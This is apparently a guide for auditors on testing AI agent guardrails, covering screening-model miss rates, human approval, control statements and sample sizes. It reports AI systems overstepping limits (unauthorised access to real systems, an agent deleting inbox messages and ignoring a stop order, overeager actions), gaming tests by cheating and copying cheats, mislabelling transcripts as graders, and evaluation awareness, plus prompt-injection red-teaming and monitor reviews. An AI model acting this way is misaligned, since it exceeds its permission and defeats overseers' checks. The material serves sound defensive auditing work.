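Real examples of agents attempting something dangerous are scarce because an agent has to make the attempt and a person has to notice it. Artificial examples are easy to produce, but they reflect what the person who wrote them thought of.

A tester can run the agent live with the guardrail in place or replay stored actions through the guardrail. Replaying is quicker and easier to repeat, but a live run also covers what the agent does after a block. This matters in auto mode because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to finish the task.

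Grading is simple if every case already has a correct answer. After a live run, evaluators still have to decide which of the agent's actions were acceptable, and they often use another AI model to do this.

Auto mode's screening model works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. Anthropic published the false-positive and false-negative rates at each stage.

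| Cases | Number | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower check can release an action but cannot block one that the filter allowed, so it lowers false alarms and raises misses. It cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but the guardrail let through about nine of the 52 real overeager actions. (The 6.6% figure is presumably an average over several passes, since a single pass over 52 cases cannot produce it.) A company guarding payments might prefer the fast filter alone and accept the interruptions.

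In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The company considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

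### Audit tests and evaluations compared

An evaluation resembles an audit test in outline, but the cases come from somewhere else.

| Step | Audit test of the 5,000-euro approval step | Evaluation of the email screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The control as the company describes it | A claim about error rates for a stated kind of bad case |
| Source of cases | The complete list of the year's orders above 5,000 euros | Emails that the tester collects, writes or generates |
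| Selection | At random from the list | By judgement, to cover the kinds of email that matter |
| Test | The tester compares each order with its approval record | The guardrail processes each email |
| Failure | An order without a valid approval | A bad email that passes, or a good one that the model stops |
| Result | The number of deviations in the sample | A miss rate and a false-alarm rate |

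An audit test can prove that a guardrail operated on real occasions, including on a day when the server crashed, but an evaluation cannot. For example, a screening model's excellent evaluation scores would not reveal that it had been switched off for all of March.

An evaluation can show how a guardrail responds to a case that has not yet occurred, such as a first forged invoice. Developers can also use it to compare designs before anyone relies on them. Anthropic tried giving its screening model more of the session to read, including the agent's own explanations. The model performed worse on the overeager actions, so the company left the explanations out.

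An auditor who draws a random sample from a complete list can estimate the deviation rate for the whole list. Evaluation cases are usually not drawn from such a list, so their results cannot be generalised in the same way. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the thousand data leaks that Anthropic generated, and it would probably miss a different percentage of a thousand generated by another tester.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that occasional, document-based audits cannot keep pace with agents. It proposes that companies turn the output of their monitoring tools into a continuous stream of pass-or-fail results. This would reveal a guardrail outage in hours instead of months, but it would reveal bad cases that the guardrail misses only if some of the checks used known bad cases. Continuous monitoring is therefore a better audit test, but it does not replace an evaluation.

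An AI control evaluation tests safeguards on the assumption that the agent itself might work against them. Testers do not have to establish how likely that is. The result supports the claim that even if the agent tried to cause a particular harm, the safeguards would probably prevent it or limit the damage.

### Three miss rates for one guardrail

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's goal is clear but the limits of the agent's permission are not. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions across 128 scenarios. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

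Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the screening model never received. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review those edits later. Only 160 of the 253 actions went to the screening model. It missed 70.3% of the ones it should have blocked, which works out at 64 misses, so the other 51 of the 115 misses never reached it. Testing only the screening model would leave those 51 out, but a company usually wants to know how well the whole guardrail works.

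Even on the actions it did receive, the screening model missed about four times as many as in Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's bad cases were ones that employees had noticed, while the independent testers looked for cases near the boundary of what a user has allowed. A company whose staff give the agent vague instructions should expect results closer to the independent test's.

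Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approvers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), a miss rate of 11%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

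These numbers should concern any company that lists human approval as a guardrail but has never tested it. They probably don't transfer exactly to real use, because the testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

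In the same study, auto mode's screening model let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. If the testers and the model erred independently, the testers should have refused about 16, based on their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. Adding a human approver after the screening model would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. To find the miss rate of two guardrails combined, a company has to test them together rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

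### Cases that do not resemble the real work

How informative a miss rate is depends on the bad actions used to measure it. In Anthropic's first evaluation, the miss rate was about three times as high for real overeager actions as for artificial examples of data leaks. The two sets also involve different kinds of harm, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

The obvious remedy is to collect real cases, which Anthropic says it will keep doing. Any company can do the same by recording each time somebody refuses, reverses or complains about something an agent did. The resulting set will be biased, because it will contain only the bad actions that people noticed. It will not include, for example, a supplier's quote that leaked without anyone realising. Real and artificial cases are useful for different reasons, so it makes sense to report them separately.

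A company can also compare outcomes in actual use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is more relevant than a laboratory score because it comes from real projects. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

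### Testers weaker than real attackers

If no attack succeeds in a test, the guardrail may be strong or the attacks may be weak. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in auto mode against planted instructions, which are commands that an outsider hides in a web page or message the agent will read. Anthropic reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models.

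The attacks were too weak against the company's latest models to show whether auto mode made a difference. With no additional safeguards, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about once in 1,100 attempts. The testers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The same attacks were much more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review, so the review appears to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A tester should always run the bad cases without the guardrail too. If they also fail without it, the test provides evidence about the agent but little about the guardrail.

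The other remedy is to use stronger testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the screening model. Apollo then tested again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the company could not have tuned the model to them. The improved model caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

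A determined fraudster could keep trying for much longer than two weeks. Readers of such a report should check how long the testers had, what they knew about the guardrail and whether they could adjust their attacks after one failed.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when its instructions or surroundings look like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the agent behaves better in tests, the results will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

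Experts who see the same behaviour in a test can disagree about its cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Better behaviour that comes from training would continue when customers use the model, but it might not if it depends on the model knowing it is being tested.

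An agent that thinks it is being tested may also do more damage than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions during cybersecurity evaluations when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. A company that runs a live test of its purchasing agent should therefore ensure that the agent cannot reach a real bank account, regardless of its instructions.

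Evaluation awareness matters most when the result depends on how often the agent tries to do something wrong. Realistic test emails help reduce this problem too. The purchasing agent's awareness cannot affect a test that replays stored emails through a screening model, because the agent takes no part. Knowing about a test can also affect how people behave. The 1,053 testers knew they were in a study, although nobody had told them which behaviour it measured.

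### Grading by another model

An evaluation with thousands of cases usually needs automatic grading, and automatic graders make mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a program to detect cheating by coding agents. In the first experiment, 22% of the submissions it flagged were not cheating (a precision of 0.78). After Vaid revised the program, its precision was between 0.994 and 1.00 in the next six experiments.

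Vaid could detect the problem because of a second round of grading. Language models that were not told which experimental condition a submission came from checked every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. A grader's misses can only be found among the unflagged submissions, but checking some of them is easy to forget. Because the second-round graders were all language models, they could share some blind spots. In the independent test of auto mode, a Claude model judged the actions of another Claude model, and people then verified the judgements.

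A grader's errors may not be random. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experimental scenarios in which models acting as agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, and they don't establish how often this happens in routine grading. They are still a reason to have a person regrade a random sample when the grader and the agent come from the same developer.

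Automatic searches can also miss cases before any grading begins, which an auditor would recognise as an incomplete population. To find the unauthorised access described above, Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. The search led to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company discovered the omission while assembling files for an outside reviewer, and found a fourth incident in those transcripts.

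Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Checking that a grader finds known cases is sensible, although four is a small number. A tester could mix fifty emails with known answers into a screening model's log and count how many the grader gets right.

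### Agents tested alone but deployed in groups

Most evaluations test one agent at a time, while companies increasingly let agents read and build on each other's work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. It lists multi-agent evaluation among the methods that still need development.

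Vaid's experiments are the most direct evidence of what tests of single agents can miss. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, and wrote down the design and analysis plan for each beforehand. Every agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code specially to satisfy them, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it submitted code that passed the faulty test.

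Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A later experiment traced most of this cheating to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when theirs didn't.

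Seeing another agent's work had an even larger effect. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

One experiment tested an AI reviewer that worked much like a screening model, reading each submission and deciding whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%, which is excellent by the usual measure. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves.

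A reviewer that also checked the later submissions would probably reject most of those cheats, so the low miss rate is still useful. But the guardrail would face many more bad cases than a test of single agents suggests, and the number of failures that get past it depends on how often agents misbehave as well as how often it misses. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks. If 7% of the agents cheat, a reviewer with this miss rate lets through 0.4 cheats on average. If 34% cheat, as in the reviewer experiment, it lets through 2.

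To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after the third round. On a second programming problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated.

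That last result is a reason not to apply the percentages to other work. The tasks were also all programming problems with one faulty test, about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model far more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

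Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. For deployment, Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. In the experiments, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat after a warning, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

A company with several purchasing agents that read the same order history can easily set up an equivalent test. The tester adds two 4,500-euro orders to the history, both marked as approved, that should have been one 9,000-euro order, and then counts how many agents split their own orders. Nobody has published such a test for purchasing, and the effect may be small.

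### How outside reviewers judged one company's evidence

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These risks are far larger than a misdirected purchase order, but auditors will be familiar with a company that claims its risk is low and offers mostly its own tests as evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but they agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models.

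They found the evidence itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that the company left out of the public version of its report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An auditor could likewise find that a purchasing agent poses a low risk of fraud because it handles only small orders, but that the company's tests of its screening model are poor. The company should not then present the low risk as proof that the screening model works. The company would lose its main reason for confidence as soon as it raised the agent's spending limit.

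Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The veto still matters because readers would not normally learn about a review that a company had blocked.

METR has had more evidence for other reviews. Its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 also drew on METR's own measurements of the model (METR, 2026). This is closer to reperformance than reviewing a company's report alone, which is closer to inspection. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared the private report and extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company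 had removed anything. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The October and November reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the extra access made. The October review does show the value of seeing individual failures, because the withheld examples lowered the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring. A company that asks an outsider to judge its guardrail should share the bad cases the guardrail missed, along with the miss rate.

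## Writing the control down and choosing how to test it

Companies often describe a guardrail in terms too vague to test, such as "the agent cannot make harmful payments". Two testers could disagree about which payments are harmful, and neither would know which records to examine or how many failures would mean the guardrail does not work. The company first has to write a control statement, which describes the guardrail precisely enough that a test could show the description to be false.

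### The seven parts of a control statement

ISO 42001 does not prescribe a format for describing a control. The seven parts below give a tester who has never seen the guardrail enough to work from.

| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | "Harmful payments" | A fraudster poses as a supplier, sends new bank details and gets the agent to pay an invoice into the fraudster's account |
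| Trigger | None | The agent submits a payment to an account other than the last one that a clerk confirmed for that supplier |
| Required action | "Cannot" | The payment system holds the payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier, on the number in the signed contract, and confirmed the new account |
| Owner | "The AI team" | The head of accounts payable |
| Evidence left behind | None | A record of each hold, with the payment number, both account numbers, the clerk's name, the number dialled, the time of the call and the decision |
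| Deviation | None | A payment reaches a changed account without a recorded call beforehand, or after a call to any other number |
| Tolerable rate | Zero, by implication | At most 1% of payments to changed accounts in a year |

The testable version covers only one kind of harmful payment. Duplicate invoices and inflated prices each need their own statement, and a company may find while writing these that it has no guardrail against one of the problems.

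KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company managers, recommends identifying where and how an error could arise in a process, then linking each risk to the controls that address it. Here the risk arises when the agent copies bank details from an invoice into a payment, so the control should trigger at the next step.

The trigger needs the most careful wording. It refers to the last account that a clerk confirmed, where a first draft would probably say "the account on file". If the agent can edit supplier records, it could save the fraudster's account number first, and the payment would then match the file and go through without a hold. Using the confirmed account prevents this, as long as the agent cannot change that entry. The phone number comes from the contract because a fraudster who forges an invoice will also put a false phone number on it.

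The written control should name the person or software that carries out the required action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it, whereas a payment system can hold a payment whatever the agent does.

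A skipped call is a deviation even if the supplier turns out to be genuine. KPMG likewise treats the failed control as the deficiency, rather than the error it missed.

For guardrails that involve judgement, the company should also set maximum miss and false-alarm rates, because neither kind of error counts as a deviation.

### Entering it in the ISO documents

The full statement is too long for the statement of applicability, but a short entry can point to it:

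*PAY-03, confirmation of changed bank details. Included to treat risk R-12, payment to an impostor. The company's own control, additional to Annex A. Owner: head of accounts payable. Details in control statement PAY-03, version 2.*

The risk number matters because a note in ISO 42001 (Bureau of Indian Standards text) says the statement of applicability must reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them. The version number lets an auditor check which wording applied when the company ran its test.

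The risk treatment plan should set out what the company will do about R-12, who will do it, by when, and how the company will evaluate the result. ISO 42001 doesn't list the plan's contents, but it requires these details when a company plans how to achieve its AI objectives, so they make a reasonable template. The plan should also include the tolerable rate, because designated managers have to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk, and they can do this properly only if they know how often the control may fail.

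The standard requires the company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The company can reasonably tell a customer that PAY-03 exists, but it should keep exact thresholds and the wording of screening rules internal, because a fraudster could use them.

### Fixed rules and permission limits

To test a fixed rule, the tester reads its settings and then tries cases close to the limit. For the rule that sends purchases above 5,000 euros to a manager, the settings include the amount, the currency, whether the amount includes tax, and who can change any of these. The tester submits orders for 4,999.99, 5,000.00 and 5,000.01 euros. The 5,000.00 order shows whether the software applies "above 5,000" or "5,000 and above".

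The tester can also try less obvious cases, such as placing an order in dollars, or creating one for 4,900 euros and raising it to 9,000 afterwards. To catch split orders as well, the company should rewrite the trigger to add up the orders placed with each supplier over, say, a week.

To test permission limits, the tester lists everything the agent's credentials allow, then uses those credentials in a test copy of the system to attempt what the agent should not be able to do, such as opening payroll or adding a supplier.

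A role's name is weak evidence of what it permits. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the action. Permission rules can also be broader than they look. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a particular language, such as Python. Anthropic considers that practically the same as allowing every command, because a Python program can do almost anything.

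The tester should also look for permissions that are harmless separately but harmful together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that an action may not itself contain the information needed to judge it.

If the purchasing agent has permission both to edit supplier records and to pay suppliers, it can pay anyone. The first draft of PAY-03 would have failed this way. The same 2026 paper also cites research showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved, so a tester should try changing an order between approval and payment.

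### The auditors' "test of one"

Auditors who would check 25 examples of a manager's work will often accept one example of an automated control working. They call this a "test of one". Toshkoff and Sacramone's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* gives an example from accounting software. Before paying an invoice, the software compares it with the purchase order and the record of goods received, and blocks the payment if the amounts or quantities differ by more than a tolerance. The tester reads the tolerance in the settings, then runs one transaction that should pass and one that should be blocked.

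According to Insight Magazine, which the Illinois CPA Society publishes for accountants, a transaction that should fail is a more informative test of automated controls in general than one that should succeed. A good order would go through even if somebody had switched the rule off.

A test of one relies on an assumption of identical behaviour. Ordinary software applies the same instructions to every order, so one order above the threshold is as informative as a thousand, provided that two conditions hold:

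- The other orders follow the same path through the software. Insight Magazine cautions that automated controls are more complex than a simple test of one transaction, because a transaction can follow many scenarios. If urgent orders go through a separate screen, they need their own test.
- Nobody changes the software or its settings during the period. The tester should keep the record of changes alongside the test result.

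### Why a screening model needs many tests

The assumption fails for a screening model because the model can respond differently to similar cases, or even to the same case. Yan tested a language model that labelled software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a permission system could apply the user's rules to them. Yan ran ten clear tools and ten difficult ones through the model ten times each. The clear tools received the same labels every time, but for five of the difficult ones, the labels for what the tool does changed between runs. A tester who chose only a clear case would have concluded that the model was perfectly consistent.

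A screening model that blocks a forged invoice may still pass the same invoice with a more polite covering note. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to minor prompt changes as one way language models can be unreliable, and argue that in many settings consistent success over repeated trials matters most.

Yan also simulated a rule that banned each type of action in turn. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A single test with a randomly chosen bad case would therefore have made this guardrail look effective about six times out of seven. (Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates could be lower on ordinary ones.)

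A tester should therefore use many different seeded cases, vary their wording and run some of them more than once. The next section covers how many. The set also needs acceptable cases, especially ones that resemble bad cases, such as a real supplier that has changed banks.

Inspecting the configuration is still useful, although it cannot replace these tests. The settings of Claude Code's auto mode include a description of the systems the company trusts, a list of actions to block and a list of exceptions, according to Anthropic. By reading these settings, a tester can find a carelessly worded exception that undoes a block rule. The tester should also find out what happens if the screening model crashes or takes too long to respond, since some systems then let the action through.

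Many companies have a person review cases where the model is unsure. This helps only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. In Yan's test, sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share of banned tools that could run without review only from 14% to 11%, and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. A company that relies on such reviews should count how often they happen and how many of the model's known mistakes they catch.

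### Human approval: a click is not a judgement

An approval log records that somebody clicked a button before the agent acted, but not whether that person read the request. Evidence from 2025 and 2026, most of it from software development, suggests that people often approve requests with little scrutiny.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do scrutinise some requests. The seeded test described in the previous section gives stronger evidence of carelessness, because paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

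In Yan's main experiment, 34 people who do not work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants approved these 40% of the time. They refused about 6% of the actions the task required. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

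Approval varied greatly between actions. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted the phone call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. A company that runs a similar test should use requests that clearly break a written rule, because otherwise it cannot tell carelessness from a difference of opinion.

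Another 35 participants first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For 81% of these rules, they chose to have the assistant ask each time. When it asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67% of them. The comparison with the first group is imperfect, partly because Yan recruited some of these participants later, but it suggests that asking the user first can be a weak guardrail even for people who chose it.

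Other research points to several reasons for careless approval:

- **Habit and pressure.** *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust.
- **Too many requests.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guardrail that asks for approval 300 times can be less safe than one that asks five times, because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the bad request arrives. This result comes from modelling, not from observing people.
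- **Uninformative requests.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely heavily on user approval, and that the only alternative is often an AI reviewer that users can barely control. A company that buys an agent may therefore have to test an approval step it did not design.

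To test the design, the tester sits with an approver and checks that a real request shows the information needed for the decision. For PAY-03, that means the old and new account numbers and the phone number from the contract, not just "Approve payment 48213?". The tester also checks that the approver has the authority to refuse requests and receives a manageable number per day.

The tester checks the control's operation by planting bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the approvers refuse. Some should arrive late in a busy day, because the testers in Anthropic's study refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. The company should make sure that a planted payment cannot leave the bank even if someone approves it. It can tell approvers that it runs such tests without saying when. It is usually better to use the results to improve the approval step than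 to discipline individuals, because approvers who fear discipline may start refusing everything.

Review time takes less work to measure, and the tester can calculate it for every request. A very short time can show that a manager did not scrutinize a request. For example, a manager who approved a twelve-page contract four seconds after opening it did not read it. A long time does not confirm scrutiny, since the manager may have opened the request and gone to lunch.

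### What logs can and cannot show

Auditors traditionally examine samples because retrieving and reading paper records takes time. An agent's records are usually in a database, where a short query can check all of them. To test PAY-03, the tester lists every payment made in the past year to a changed account and looks for a recorded call before each one. The query should also compare times, because a call the clerk made after the money left does not count.

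Testing the whole population removes the risk of an unlucky sample and finds rare deviations. If 3 of 600 payments went out without a call, a random sample of 25 would miss all three about 88% of the time.

Somebody has to investigate the exceptions the query produces before calling them deviations. A clerk may have recorded the call under the wrong payment number, for example. PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis in the Federal Register (2024) address how auditors should investigate the items that such tests pick out. They also cover the reliability of outside information that a company supplies in electronic form, such as a downloaded bank statement, which an employee could edit before passing it on.

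The tester should compare the bank's records with the company's own log in both directions, because a payment that appears in the log but not in the bank's records may indicate faulty logging. The tester should also check who can write to the log, because a log that looks complete is weak evidence if the agent can edit or delete entries.

Even a perfect log does not identify the bad actions that the guardrail missed. Reading a random sample of the emails that the screening model passed rarely finds uncommon misses. If one in 1,000 passed emails is bad, a reader who checks 200 has an 18% chance of finding any. Reading the blocked emails is a much better use of time, because there are fewer of them and every harmless one is a false alarm. To find misses, the company needs seeded cases, along with complaints from suppliers and other outsiders about what the guardrail missed.

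### Matching the test to the guardrail

| Guardrail | Test of design | Test of operation | Usual mistake | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Read the settings, then try cases on either side of the limit for each path | Check every transaction in the period against the rule, and review changes to the settings | Testing only a case that should pass | The test gives the same result with the rule switched off |
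| Permission limit | List what the credentials allow, including combinations, and attempt forbidden actions | Review access records and every change to permissions in the period | Trusting the name of a role | The agent's credentials work on a system that the role should exclude |
| Screening model | Read the instructions and exceptions, then measure misses and false alarms on many seeded cases | Match every action to a screening record, and plant cases during the period | Treating one blocked example as proof | Reworded or repeated versions of the example get through |
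| Human approval | Check what approvers see, their authority and their workload | Match every action to an earlier approval, plant bad requests and examine review times | Counting clicks as judgements | Approvers accept planted requests, or decide faster than anyone could read |

### Does a tolerable rate license harm?

Some managers will refuse to sign a document that says 1% of payments may skip a fraud check. They may worry that staff will treat the 1% as an allowance, or that a lawyer will quote it in court after a fraud. Others will object that a company should not plan to tolerate any failures that help criminals.

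The main reply is that the control has a failure rate whether or not anyone writes it down. Clerks sometimes forget to phone. If the company keeps the agent running, it accepts whatever the rate is, and without a stated limit nobody has to act when the rate rises from 1% to 10%. Setting the limit after the test is hardly better, because the company will be strongly tempted to choose a number the control has already met.

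A stated rate also lets managers estimate the harm they are accepting. Suppose the company makes 600 payments to changed accounts each year, and 12 of the changes are fraudulent. If clerks skip 1% of calls at random, the company should expect to pay a fraudster without a call 0.12 times a year, or about once every eight years. At 20,000 euros per fraud, that is an average loss of 2,400 euros a year.

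The estimate assumes that clerks skip calls at random, so the objection has some merit. Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent, and urgency might lead a clerk to skip the call. If clerks skipped 5% of calls for fraudulent requests, the expected loss would be 12,000 euros a year, but the overall deviation rate could still be close to 1%. The company should therefore examine the circumstances of each deviation as well as the total.

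The company also has to deal with each failure, even when the rate is tolerable. The clerk who skipped a call still has to make it, and if the supplier was fake, the company should try to recover the money. The rate only determines whether the company can keep relying on the control as a whole.

For some guardrails, the company should set the allowed failure rate at zero. If the payment system is supposed to hold every payment to a changed account and misses one, the software has a defect that will probably affect other payments too. Setting the rate at zero commits the company to investigating every failure, but it doesn't show that failures never happen. Where even one failure would be unacceptable, the company should add a second guardrail or limit the damage, for example by capping the first payment to any new account at 500 euros.

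## How many test cases are enough

Suppose a company will tolerate a 1% miss rate from the model that screens its purchasing agent's emails. A tester plants 25 bad emails and the model blocks all of them. A model that misses one bad email in twenty would also block all 25 more than a quarter of the time. The tester needs to know how many bad emails the model must block, without a miss, to justify the claim that it meets the 1% limit.

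### The zero-failure rule

If a guardrail misses a share p of bad cases, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, it catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants this probability to be small when the true miss rate is as high as the limit, because otherwise a guardrail that fails the limit could easily pass the test. For 95% confidence, it has to be at most 5%. In general, for a confidence level C,

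(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 cases with no misses. The same formula works for deviations, but the tester counts occasions when the control should have operated rather than bad cases.

| Tolerable rate | Clean cases needed at 90% confidence | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
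| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

If a guardrail passes all n test cases, the "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A failure-rate limit ten times stricter therefore needs about ten times as many cases.

The formula also works in reverse. After n clean cases, the highest failure rate not ruled out is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). For 25 clean cases, a common audit sample, this is 8.8% at 90% confidence and 11.3% at 95%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that would let an agent act without review after ten clean approvals, and finds that these do not rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

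That figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, and a best guess would be lower. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of a failure on the eleventh action would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%. A company deciding whether to rely on a guardrail usually cares more about the bound, because it shows how often the guardrail could fail even though the test found no failures.

"95% confidence" means that a guardrail whose true error rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. As *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for a detector of AI-written text, the bound is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit, and it does not mean that no errors will occur.

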